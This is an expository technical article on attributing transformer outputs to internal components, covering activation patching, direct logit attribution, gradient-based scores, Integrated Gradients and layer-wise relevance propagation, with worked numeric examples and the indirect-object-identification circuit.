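# Attribution inside neural networks without counterfactual inputs: what one forward and one backward pass can recover, and what needs interventions

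## What does it mean to credit an output to part of a network?

Attribution means dividing the credit for a neural network's output among the things that produced it. These may be inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence. In research on language models, they are increasingly internal parts, such as attention heads, neurons, or directions in the network's internal vectors. The usual aim is to find out how a model arrived at an answer, which nobody can read directly from billions of parameters.

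An analyst can credit an output to part of a network in two ways. One is to run the network once, record everything it computes, and work out from the record how much each part contributed. The other is to change a part, run the network again, and measure how the output changes. The first method takes less computation than changing parts one by one, but the two often give different numbers. A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show why.

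### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) starts its description of the architecture from the residual stream, the approach that best suits attribution.

An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position: a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer makes two additions, one from its attention heads and one from its MLP (short for multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network). No layer erases what is already there, so the state after the last layer is literally a sum:

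final state = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLPs

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value, from the stream at each position. To update position i, the head takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every position up to and including i, divides by the square root of the head's dimension, and applies softmax, which turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. The head then uses those weights to take a weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. The values form the content path, which carries the information, and the queries and keys form the selection path, which determines the positions it comes from.

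MLPs work on one position at a time. In an older model such as GPT-2, each neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its own input vector, applies a nonlinear function, and adds its own output vector to the stream, scaled by the result. Newer models mostly use gated MLPs, which Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, write neuron by neuron:

neuron's output = σ(x · w_gate) × (x · w_up) × w_down

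Here x is the normalised stream and σ is a nonlinear function. The neuron computes two numbers from the same x and multiplies them. The up-projection (x · w_up) belongs to the content path and the gate to the selection path.

The network normalises the stream before each block. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which Llama models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both divisors depend on the whole vector, so the size of one component's contribution after normalisation depends on everything else in the stream at that point.

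After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final state into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit is meaningful only relative to the others. Researchers therefore often prefer to explain the difference between two logits, such as those of the right answer and a wrong one.

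A forward pass is one run of the network on one input. Software can store every intermediate value from that run, including the residual stream at each layer, the attention weights, the neuron activations and the divisors used in normalisation. A backward pass uses these stored values to apply the chain rule from one chosen output number back to the input. This single pass gives the derivative of that number with respect to every activation in the network. A different output number needs a new backward pass.

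### Contribution, sensitivity and effect

"How much did this component matter?" can mean at least three things. A component's contribution is its share in a sum that accounts for the output of one run. Its sensitivity is the derivative of the output with respect to it. Its effect is how much the output changes when we set the component to a different value and recompute the rest of the network.

Sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, while a contribution is measured in units of output, as *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out for networks used in geoscience. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a linear forecast of someone's capital in ten years, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are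 two investments. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so an extra euro adds far more to the forecast if it goes into x2. But if the investor put 10,000 euros into x1 and 100 into x2, the contributions are 10,500 and 1,000 euros, and x1 accounts for most of the capital. In a linear model like this one, the contribution equals the effect of removing the input, so removing x1 lowers the forecast by exactly 10,500 euros.

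For internal components, the standard way to measure an effect is activation patching. Write f(x) for the output on input x, and do(c = v) for overwriting component c with the value v and recomputing everything downstream. Then

effect of patching c = f(x | do(c = v)) − f(x)

The replacement v comes from a run on another input. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, gives a simple example. The first run, on "The Eiffel Tower is in", supplies the activations. The second, on "The Colosseum is in", gives the model's normal answer, "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carried some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. The Eiffel Tower prompt is the counterfactual input, which differs from the original input in a chosen respect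 and supplies the replacement. Ablation is the same operation, but the replacement is zero, an average, or the value from a random sample.

The formula subtracts the original output from the patched one, so removing something that raised the output gives a negative effect. Comparing an effect with a contribution therefore requires flipping the effect's sign, which gives the drop in output.

Now take a small network with two inputs. ReLU is the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

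h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − 3·x2)
y = 2·h1 + h2

At x = (2, 1) the forward pass gives h1 = 3, h2 = ReLU(−1) = 0 and y = 6. The backward pass multiplies slopes along each route. A ReLU has slope 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, so everything that would pass through h2 vanishes and only the route through h1 remains. The gradient is (2, 2). Multiplying each input by its gradient gives contributions of 4 and 2, which add up to the whole output of 6. (Adding up in this way is called completeness, or conservation.)

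Setting x1 to zero lowers h1 to 1, leaves h2 off, and lowers y from 6 to 2. This drop of 4 equals x1's contribution. Setting x2 to zero lowers h1 from 3 to 2, which reduces y by 2, but it also removes the −3·x2 term that kept h2 off. h2 is now 2, so y = 4 + 2 = 6, the same as before.

| | Contribution | Sensitivity | Drop when set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| x2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

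So x2 supplied a third of the output, the output responds to it, and removing it changes nothing. All three statements are true. In the actual run, 2 of the 6 units came from x2 through h1. The output would still have been 6 without x2, because h2 would have made up the loss.

A result in Ancona and colleagues' paper explains where the numbers differ. The drop from zeroing an input equals the input times the average slope between zero and its actual value, with the other inputs held fixed. For x1 the slope is 2 throughout, so the local gradient equals the average. For x2 the slope is −1 up to x2 = 2/3, where h2 switches off, and 2 from there to 1. The changes over those two stretches cancel exactly, so zeroing x2 causes no drop, but the backward pass at x2 = 1 computes only the slope of the last stretch.

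The effect of x2 also depends on the value that replaces it, so any claim about that effect must specify the value. If x2 is replaced with 2 instead of 0, y rises from 6 to 8, as the gradient would have predicted, because h2 stays off.

The error can also go the other way. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) considers a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the sensitivity and the input times the gradient are both zero, even though setting the input to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Here the product fails even as a contribution, because a score of 0 does not account for an output of 1. A contribution always comes from some rule for dividing up the output, and input times gradient is only one such rule.

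In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that behave chaotically, so that they could derive reference answers from the equations. They needed separate references for sensitivity and for attribution, and concluded that the families of methods measure different things instead of approximating one true explanation. Their network was tiny compared with language models, so this is better evidence that the distinction matters than of how large the gap is in larger networks.

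### Why do without a second input?

Patching directly measures what would happen under a change, but analysts look for alternatives partly because of the labour it requires. The first shortcoming that Ferrando and colleagues list for circuit analysis by intervention is the effort of designing prompt templates and a matching counterfactual dataset. The two prompts should differ in only one respect. They usually also need the same number of tokens, since a patch copies an activation from a position in one prompt to the corresponding position in the other. This is manageable for "The Colosseum is in", but for a paragraph that a model wrote in answer to an open question, there may be no second input that changes only one thing. One of the main reasons Ferrando and Voita (2024) give for abandoning patching in *Information Flow Routes* is that it restricts the analyst to a few templates prepared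 in advance.

The answer also depends on which prompts are paired. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give several examples for the Colosseum prompt. Pairing it with a prompt about the Louvre locates the parts that handle the landmark, and pairing it with an Italian translation locates the parts that register the language. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" locates the parts that determine which fact about the Colosseum the model retrieves. Patching misses any part that works identically on both prompts, even if that part is necessary. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that varying the metric and method could also lead to different interpretations.

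Heimersheim and Nanda regard this selectivity as an advantage. They recommend paired prompts over ablation because the analyst can choose what to vary and hold the rest constant, and because the activations tend to stay closer to those the model normally produces. That seems right when the analyst already has a contrast in mind, but someone who only wants to know what produced a given output has to invent one.

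Attribution without a counterfactual input still needs a comparison. Higgs and colleagues classify input-times-gradient as attribution with an implicit baseline, where the baseline is the reference value against which a score is measured. The method sets this baseline, and the user may not notice it.

Then there is cost. Suppose an analyst wants a score for each of n components on one prompt.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Second input? |
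|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that use only stored activations | 1 | 0 | no |
| Activation times gradient | 1 | 1 | no |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 | yes |
| Zero ablation, one component at a time | n + 1 | 0 | no |
| Activation patching, one component at a time | n + 2 | 0 | yes |

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the gradient by the change in an activation between two inputs. Zero ablation is an intervention that doesn't need the second input, but it still needs a separate run for each component.

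Running n + 2 passes is manageable for GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. The number is much larger for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads in total and about 14,000 neurons in each layer. There are even more connections between components, and Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) estimate in *Every Component is a Lookup* that intervening on them takes roughly one forward pass per connection.

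Jantsch and colleagues timed their method, which uses one forward and one backward pass, against activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On short factual sentences, their method took 5 seconds and patching took 15. On a reading-comprehension dataset with long passages, their method took 129 seconds and patching took 5,371. Ferrando and Voita report that on a batch of 50 prompts, their single-pass method took 5 seconds and a patching-based search took 8 minutes, but the two were doing different tasks, because the search tested connections by removing them.

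### The indirect object identification task

To judge an attribution, researchers want a case where most of the answer is already known. For language models, the usual choice is indirect object identification (IOI). The model receives the start of a sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once.

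Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, set out to explain how GPT-2 small does this. Over 100,000 such sentences the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with a mean difference of 3.56. The team started at the logits and worked backwards with path patching, a form of activation patching that lets a change reach only chosen later parts. Replacement activations came from sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, in which nothing is repeated and no answer is correct. They ended up with a circuit (a subset of components held to carry out the task) of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Its main line runs as follows:

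1. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write into the stream that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads, which depend on previous token heads, supply the same signal by another route.
2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the end of the sentence. They pick up this signal from the second "John" and alter the queries of the name mover heads, which then attend less to "John".
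3. Name mover heads, also at the end, attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The two remaining classes are negative name mover heads and backup name mover heads. Negative name mover heads lower the logit of the name they attend to. Backup name mover heads do little until someone disables the regular name movers, and then take over their function, much as h2 does in the small network above.

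When Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over three-name sentences, the logit difference fell by 0.46, so the 26 heads kept 87% of the model's performance. Faithfulness is how well a circuit or a set of scores predicts behaviour under interventions like this one.

The circuit is a hard test for methods that rely on a single run, because the S-inhibition heads work through queries, on the selection path. A method that follows only the values will miss how these heads act. Jantsch and colleagues, Ferrando and Voita, and Chen and colleagues all test their methods on this circuit.

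It is not ground truth, however. The interventions covered only attention heads, yet the model fails the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are disabled together. The interventions would also miss a head that does the same work in two-name and three-name sentences, for the reason given above about pairs.

Later work also casts doubt on whether the task has a single circuit. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced individual prompts without counterfactual inputs and found that GPT-2's circuits depend heavily on the order of the names. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) found circuits separately for variants of the task and tested each on its partner variant. In GPT-2 small, the circuits transferred in only one direction for six of the seven pairs and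 in neither direction for the other. If a method's result for a particular sentence differs from the 26 heads, the method may therefore be wrong, or it may have found what the model did with that sentence.

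## What do one forward and one backward pass recover exactly?

A forward pass gives every activation exactly, apart from rounding, but not how the output depends on each one. The backward pass gives that dependence as derivatives.

### The derivative as a tiny intervention

Suppose an analyst shifts a component from its actual value c by a small amount ε in the direction v, and recomputes everything downstream. The output becomes

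f(x | do(c → c + εv)) = f(x) + ε(g · v) + o(ε)

where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the component and o(ε) is an error that shrinks faster than ε. The derivative is therefore itself the result of an intervention, and for a vanishingly small intervention it is exact. It allows for everything that would change downstream, including attention weights and normalisation divisors. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*, interpret gradients in this way, as answers to counterfactual questions about small moves. One backward pass answers the question for every component and every direction.

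One forward and one backward pass do not determine how far an activation can move before the linear estimate becomes inaccurate. Patching and ablation usually move activations a long way, and a derivative at one point contains no information about how the function curves farther away.

### Direct contributions to a logit

A derivative alone does not divide up the output. For that, the analyst can use the fact that the final state of the residual stream is a sum. Write C_i for what component i added to the stream at the last position, σ for the divisor in the final normalisation, and u_t for the unembedding vector of token t, with the normalisation's learned weights multiplied in. Then

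logit of t = Σ_i (C_i · u_t) / σ + constant

Each term in the sum is a component's direct logit attribution, and computing it requires no backward pass. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive it by treating the normalisation as linear, which it is once σ is fixed at its value from the run. (LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean is already linear, and the constant includes any biases.) The terms and the constant add up exactly to the run's logit, because σ is the number the network divided by. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) uses the same formula and describes the fixed divisor as an approximation, but it is one only when someone uses a term to predict what would happen without the component.

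Rushing and Nanda also subtract the average logit, so a component that raises every logit equally gets no credit. Taking the difference between two logits has the same effect.

The sum can be split further, because an MLP's output is itself a sum over neurons and a head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) splits a head's direct contribution by source token. For the sentence about Mary and John, an analyst could work out how much of a name mover head's push towards "Mary" came from the position of "Mary" and how much from other positions.

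*Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (2026) studies a transformer that plans routes from node to node and can output an abort token when a route contains an invalid step. On one class of sequences ending in such a step, the abort logit was 29.0, of which the MLP contributed 29.6 and everything before it −0.7. Swapping the previous node to make the step valid lowered the logit to 0.3 and the MLP's contribution to 1.5, and barely changed the rest. So the abort signal reaches the logit through the MLP, but the MLP could compute it only because attention had fetched the identity of the previous node, and direct attribution gives attention almost no credit for that.

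The main limitation of direct logit attribution is that it captures only a component's direct contribution. Rushing and Nanda point out that a component can help by boosting the right token directly or by producing something that later components use. In the indirect object circuit, for example, direct logit attribution credits the name mover heads with the effect of the S-inhibition heads.

Later layers can also undo what a component wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear case in a four-layer model. Six of the eight heads in the third layer read the output of one first-layer head and write roughly its negative, which removes about 90% of that output from the residual stream. Direct logit attribution gives the first-layer head a large score and the erasing heads a large score of the opposite sign. The total is right,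 but the first-layer head's score alone overstates its contribution.

Janiak and colleagues then wrote prompts to exploit this, such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". The first-layer head appeared to favour "bottom" over "top". When they replaced that head's input with activations from 300 unrelated texts, its attribution score stayed the same, so it cannot have been using the prompt to choose the word. The scores of four other high-scoring heads changed a lot under the same test.

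How often this matters in practice seems to vary. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared each layer's direct contribution with the effect of ablating it, using factual prompts and a 7-billion-parameter model. The two correlated poorly except in the late layers. The direct contribution was usually larger, even though ablating a layer also removes its effects through later layers. The team traced this to later layers that compensate for the loss. By contrast, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) checked direct logit attribution against ablations of individual heads on its own reasoning prompts and found strong agreement. Researchers who rely on these scores would benefit from running the same check.

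### What the fixed divisor leaves out

A component's direct contribution can differ from its effect even in the last layer, where only the normalisation follows it. Suppose three components add up to a final state of (3, 4), the normalisation divides by the vector's length, and a token's unembedding vector is (1, 0). The length is 5, so the token's logit is 3/5 = 0.6.

| Component | Output | Direct logit attribution | Output times gradient | Drop in logit when removed |
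|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.5, 2) | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (1.5, 0) | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| C | (0, 2) | 0 | −0.19 | −0.23 |

A supplied half of the logit, but removing it leaves the logit unchanged. A points in the same direction as the whole state, so removing it only halves the state's length, and dividing by that length cancels the change. C contributed nothing directly, but it lengthened the state and so shrank the other contributions. Removing C therefore raises the logit.

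For a component in this position, Rushing and Nanda derive the exact change. With S for the divisor before the ablation and S′ for the divisor after it,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

For A, S/S′ is 2, so the formula gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Real models behave this way too. For one late head in Pythia-160M, the divisor was measured on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct contribution was highest. It shrank on about 91% of those tokens when the head's output was replaced with its output from another text, and on all of them when the output was replaced with zero.

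Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, found the same problem in a video classifier built from state-space layers, which pass information along a recurrent state instead of using attention. Projecting onto the classifier's own weights reproduces the logit exactly but gives credit to tokens that only rescale the stream. The part of the direction responsible for this made up 32% to 44% of it. Using the gradient at the final state would remove that part, but a single block typically moved the stream by 24% of its length, and the first block by 97%, which is too far for one gradient. *READ* therefore averages the gradient along each block's step, using only vectors that the forward pass has already produced.

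### Connections and paths

So far each component has had a single score. To score a connection between two components, an analyst can again use the additive stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a channel through which all layers communicate. If component s sends C_s into the stream and component r reads it, the score of the connection is

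score(s → r) = C_s · g_r

where g_r is the gradient at r's input, counting only the influence that passes through r. This is the derivative of the output with respect to the strength of that one connection. If r alone read C_s amplified by 1%, the output would change by about 1% of the score.

Adding the scores of all connections out of s, including the one straight to the logits, gives C_s times the full gradient at s. This product of activation and gradient is the usual single-pass score for a component, and at the input it is called input times gradient. The backward pass has already computed each g_r, so scoring another connection takes one dot product and no further runs. Jantsch and colleagues also score a component by a dot product with a vector carried back from the target, but they modify the backward pass to get that vector.

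By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to a component is a sum over all paths, or chains of connections, from the component to the output. Each path contributes the product of the slopes along it. GPT-2 small has 24 blocks, and a signal can pass through or skip each one, which gives 2^24, or about 17 million, paths even without distinguishing heads, neurons or positions.

Backpropagation never lists them. If three routes with slopes a1, a2, a3 lead into a component and four with slopes b1 to b4 lead out, the twelve paths through it have a total slope of

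(a1 + a2 + a3) × (b1 + b2 + b3 + b4)

which takes one multiplication instead of twelve. The backward pass does the same at every node, so its cost grows with the number of connections, while the number of paths usually grows exponentially with depth. The sum over all paths through a component therefore costs nothing extra.

The derivative is a sum over paths, so it doesn't show how much each path contributes. Two large paths of opposite sign can cancel and leave a derivative of zero, and one dominant path can give the same total as a thousand small ones. Listing the paths separately takes a lot of computation. Du and colleagues describe earlier work that went through 40,000 paths in a two-layer recurrent network. The follow-up to that work had to approximate when it moved to the transformer BERT.

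Some questions about paths take less computation to answer, though. Du and colleagues noticed that backpropagation still works if other operations replace addition and multiplication, as long as they follow the same distributive rule. Replacing the sum with a maximum makes the pass return the path that carries the most gradient, in the same linear time. When they applied this to BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs, they found that most of the gradient through the last attention layer went through the keys of the subject's tokens.

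Elhage and colleagues group paths by length instead. In a model with only attention layers, fixing the attention weights at their recorded values turns the logits into a sum with one term for the embedding, one for each head, one for each pair of heads in sequence, and so on. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of layers, and the number of triples with the cube. They measured how much each length matters by rerunning the model with the recorded weights, one extra run per length, while limiting how many heads a signal could pass through. In their two-layer model, pairs made little difference.

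### Integrated Gradients

Activation times gradient is an exact derivative, but in general it fails to add up to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced Integrated Gradients to repair this. The method follows the straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x and averages the gradient along the way:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Completeness follows from the chain rule. The rate at which F changes with α is the sum over i of (x_i − x′_i) times the derivative in direction i. Integrating that rate from α = 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x′), and integrating it term by term gives the attributions, so the attributions add up to that difference. For the function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½, so the attribution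 is 2 × ½ = 1, whereas input times gradient gave 0.

Completeness still does not determine a unique attribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example of min(x1, x2) at x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, with a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x1, because x1 is the smaller value all along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches inputs on one at a time and averages over all orders, assigns one half to each. The paper says that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

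The integral also has a cost. In practice it takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations, which is no longer a single pass. For one class of networks, however, the integral has a closed form. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, consider functions for which scaling the input by any positive α scales the output by a fixed power of α:

F(αx) = α^k · F(x), with k ≥ 1

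Differentiating both sides with respect to x_i gives α · F_i(αx) = α^k · F_i(x), where F_i is the derivative in direction i. Dividing by α gives

F_i(αx) = α^(k−1) · F_i(x)

So the gradient anywhere on the line from zero to x is a known multiple of the gradient at x. With a zero baseline, the integral becomes

IG_i(x) = x_i · F_i(x) · ∫₀¹ α^(k−1) dα = x_i · F_i(x) / k

One forward and one backward pass suffice. When k = 1, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients from zero are the same thing.

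A ReLU network without biases has k = 1, since doubling the input doubles every activation and no neuron switches on or off. Leaky ReLUs, max pooling, average pooling and skip connections keep k = 1. Biases break this, since doubling x does not double ax + b when b is nonzero. Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers with and without biases and compared input times gradient with numerically computed Integrated Gradients. The mean relative difference was between 79% and 98% with biases and at most 1.2% without them. Removing the biases reduced accuracy only slightly, with the largest drop in top-5 accuracy being from 92.6% to 91.1%, for ResNet-50.

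Transformers do not qualify, because softmax attention and smooth activations such as GELU do not scale by a fixed power. A gated neuron with a ReLU gate would have k = 2 on its own, because it multiplies two numbers that each scale with the input, so input times gradient would count its output twice. In a stack of layers with skip connections, such terms mix with terms that have other values of k, so no single k fits. Normalisation has k = 0, because scaling its input leaves its output unchanged, which is why the gradient scores for A, B and C in the table add up to zero instead of 0.6.

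Even when the theorem holds, an input's contribution may not predict the effect of removing that input. The network with neurons h1 and h2 satisfies the theorem's conditions, so the contribution of 2 for x2 is also its Integrated Gradients score, yet setting x2 to zero leaves the output unchanged. Integrated Gradients scales all the inputs together, so it never evaluates the network at the point where x2 is zero and x1 is at full strength.

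### A whole language model as a linear map

If a transformer doesn't have the required property, an analyst can force it to. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, starts from the observation that each operation in many current models has the form A(x) · x, a matrix that depends on the input times the input itself. For normalisation, A(x) is division by σ. For attention, it contains the attention weights and the value matrix. For a gated MLP, it contains the gate. Golden lets the forward pass run normally, then freezes each A(x), meaning that the backward pass treats it as a constant. Differentiating what remains gives the "detached Jacobian", with one matrix J_i for each input token:

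output embedding = J_1·x_1 + J_2·x_2 + … + J_n·x_n

Here x_i is the embedding of token i, and the output embedding is the final vector the model uses to compute its logits. In Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the sum reproduces the output embedding with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in double precision, which is close to rounding error. The same sum is far less accurate with the ordinary Jacobian, where nothing is frozen.

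Computing the full matrices takes more than one backward pass, because each output coordinate needs its own. In Llama 3.2 3B each matrix is 3,072 by 3,072, and computing the matrices for eight tokens took about ten seconds. A single logit needs only one backward pass through the frozen network. That pass gives one vector per token, and the dot product of that vector with the token's embedding is the token's contribution to the logit. The frozen network is linear, so this is input times gradient with k = 1, and the contributions sum exactly to the logit.

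The small error holds only for the input where Golden's map was computed, because the map is just "pointwise" linear. A bias-free ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the same matrix holds for a whole region of nearby inputs. Golden's matrices are already very different a short distance away in embedding space, because the attention weights, gates and divisors have all changed. If one word in the prompt is replaced, the old map no longer gives the model's output.

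The error also doesn't test the choice of what to freeze. If a neuron multiplies a gate of 3 by an up-projection of 4, freezing the gate credits all 12 to the content path, freezing the up-projection credits all 12 to the selection path, and a third rule could split the credit evenly. All three reproduce the output exactly. An exact sum describes one run under a chosen rule, and its exactness is no evidence of what the model would do if something changed.

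### The zero that nobody chose

Golden's sum uses no second input, but its baseline is a vector of zeros. The sum has no constant term, and J_i·x_i is the amount by which the frozen map's output would change if zeros replaced token i's embedding. With another reference vector x′_i, the contribution would be J_i·(x_i − x′_i), and the contributions would add up to the difference between two outputs of the frozen map. Using zeros simplifies the algebra, but there is no particular reason to think that a vector of zeros represents a neutral word.

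Hesse and colleagues acknowledge making the same choice in their own method. They defend zero as reasonable because a network without biases outputs zero when its input is zero, but they warn that features with values near zero will tend to get low scores. For example, if zero encodes black, the pixels of a black cat get a score of zero no matter how much the classifier relies on them.

Direct logit attribution scores each component against a baseline in which it writes nothing to the stream. This is partly why the first-layer head misleadingly seemed to favour "bottom". The head added to the logit difference relative to that baseline, but it added about the same amount on 300 unrelated texts, so its score relative to its own average would have been close to zero.

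## What must be assumed about attention, normalisation and gates?

Multiplying each token's embedding by its gradient is the simplest way to score a prompt with one forward and one backward pass, but it works badly on transformers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri et al., 2025) tested it on about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences where a noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and its verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". The subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural, so a good explanation of that choice should give "keys" a high score. In GPT-2 small, the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens in 26% of sentences, compared with 28% for random scores and 87% for the best method tested.

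The gradient is correct, but in a transformer these products don't add up to the output. Normalisation, activation functions and multiplication each break the sum in a different way. Researchers correct for this by changing the backward pass at those operations. They leave the forward pass unchanged, and each change to the backward pass requires an assumption.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

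Most of the repairs come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method to find which pixels led an image classifier to its answer. LRP starts from the output number and passes it back one layer at a time. At each neuron, a rule divides the amount it receives among the neuron's inputs, so the total stays the same in every layer. The amount that ends up at an input or component is its relevance, the LRP term for its contribution.

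Suppose neuron k adds up a_i·w_ik over its inputs i, where a_i is an activation and w_ik a weight. The basic rule sends input i the amount

R(i ← k) = R_k × a_i·w_ik / Σ_h a_h·w_hk

An input that supplied 30% of the sum gets 30% of the neuron's relevance. For linear layers, this is equivalent to input times gradient. If R_k equals the neuron's sum times its gradient g_k, the sum cancels and input i's share is a_i·w_ik·g_k. Summing over k gives a_i times the gradient at i, by the chain rule.

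Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints, not an algorithm, and warned that a rule can satisfy the constraints without being meaningful. A neuron might have two inputs that contribute +5 and −3 to a sum of 2, and a relevance of 2.

| Rule | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to contribution | 5 | −3 |
| In proportion to absolute size | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Positive contributions count double | 2.86 | −0.86 |
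| Positive contributions only | 2 | 0 |

All four rows add up to 2, so completeness allows many answers even in a linear layer. The second row follows Bach and colleagues' example of a bad rule, which gives positive credit to an input that lowered the sum. The last two rows belong to the γ-rule family, which suppresses negative contributions to reduce noise. Only the first row matches the effect of removing each input.

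LRP was applied first to image classifiers, then to recurrent networks and transformers. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used it to score attention heads, stopping the backward pass at the layer containing them. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) identified where credit stops summing to the output in a transformer, and treated the quantities responsible as constants. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) replaced some of those constants with rules that let credit reach the queries and keys.

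### Normalisation

Scaling the input of a normalisation layer leaves its output unchanged, which is why the gradient scores of components A, B and C in the earlier example added up to zero. Ali and colleagues give the precise result for LayerNorm:

Σ R(inputs) = (1 − Var / (Var + δ)) × Σ R(outputs)

Var is the variance of the entries, and δ is a small constant that LayerNorm adds to avoid dividing by zero. With a variance of 1 and a δ of one millionth, only about a millionth of the total credit passes through LayerNorm. Individual entries can still have large scores, but they nearly cancel when summed.

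Freezing the divisor fixes this by making the layer linear. It restores the direct logit attributions for A, B and C, which do add up to the logit, but C's attribution no longer reflects its effect in lowering the logit.

Achtibat and colleagues derive the same rule from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by a straight line through its value at some reference point. If the reference point is the actual input, the line's constant term gets nearly all the credit. The inputs get all of it if the reference point is zero and the constant term is left out, so freezing the divisor amounts to choosing a baseline of zero.

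A missing rule for a layer is easy to overlook. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) applied existing transformer rules to five image models and used ordinary gradients for the layers that had no published rule. The total relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times too large. Checking the total would have exposed the fault, but the heat maps still did well on tests of whether the highest-scoring pixel falls on the object, since a map that sums to zero still has a highest-scoring pixel.

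### Activation functions

SiLU, the activation function in Llama's MLPs, is x · sigmoid(x), where the sigmoid factor lies between 0 and 1. At x = 2, the factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The slope there is 1.09, so input times gradient gives 2.18, which is more than the neuron's output. For negative inputs, the sign can also be wrong. At x = −2, the output is −0.24, but input times gradient gives +0.18.

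Both errors arise because the derivative includes the change in the sigmoid factor. Freezing that factor at 0.88 gives 2 × 0.88 = 1.76. In LRP, this is called the identity rule, because an activation function has only one input, which receives all the relevance at its output.

Freezing the sigmoid factor in SiLU is the least controversial of the repairs. At an input of 2, it gives an attribution of 1.76, which is also how much the output would fall if the input were set to zero. The two agree because SiLU(0) is 0, so the frozen factor equals the average slope between 0 and 2. The same holds for GELU.

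### Products and gates

Multiplication is harder to attribute because neither input has any effect on the output when the other is zero. For f = ab with a = 2 and b = 3, the output is 6.

| Rule | Credit to a | Credit to b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Split equally | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Freeze b | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Freeze a | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The first row correctly gives the effect of setting either input to zero, which lowers the output by 6. But the two effects sum to 12, so they can't both be shares of an output of 6. The other three rows are all complete but disagree, so choosing between them requires a further argument.

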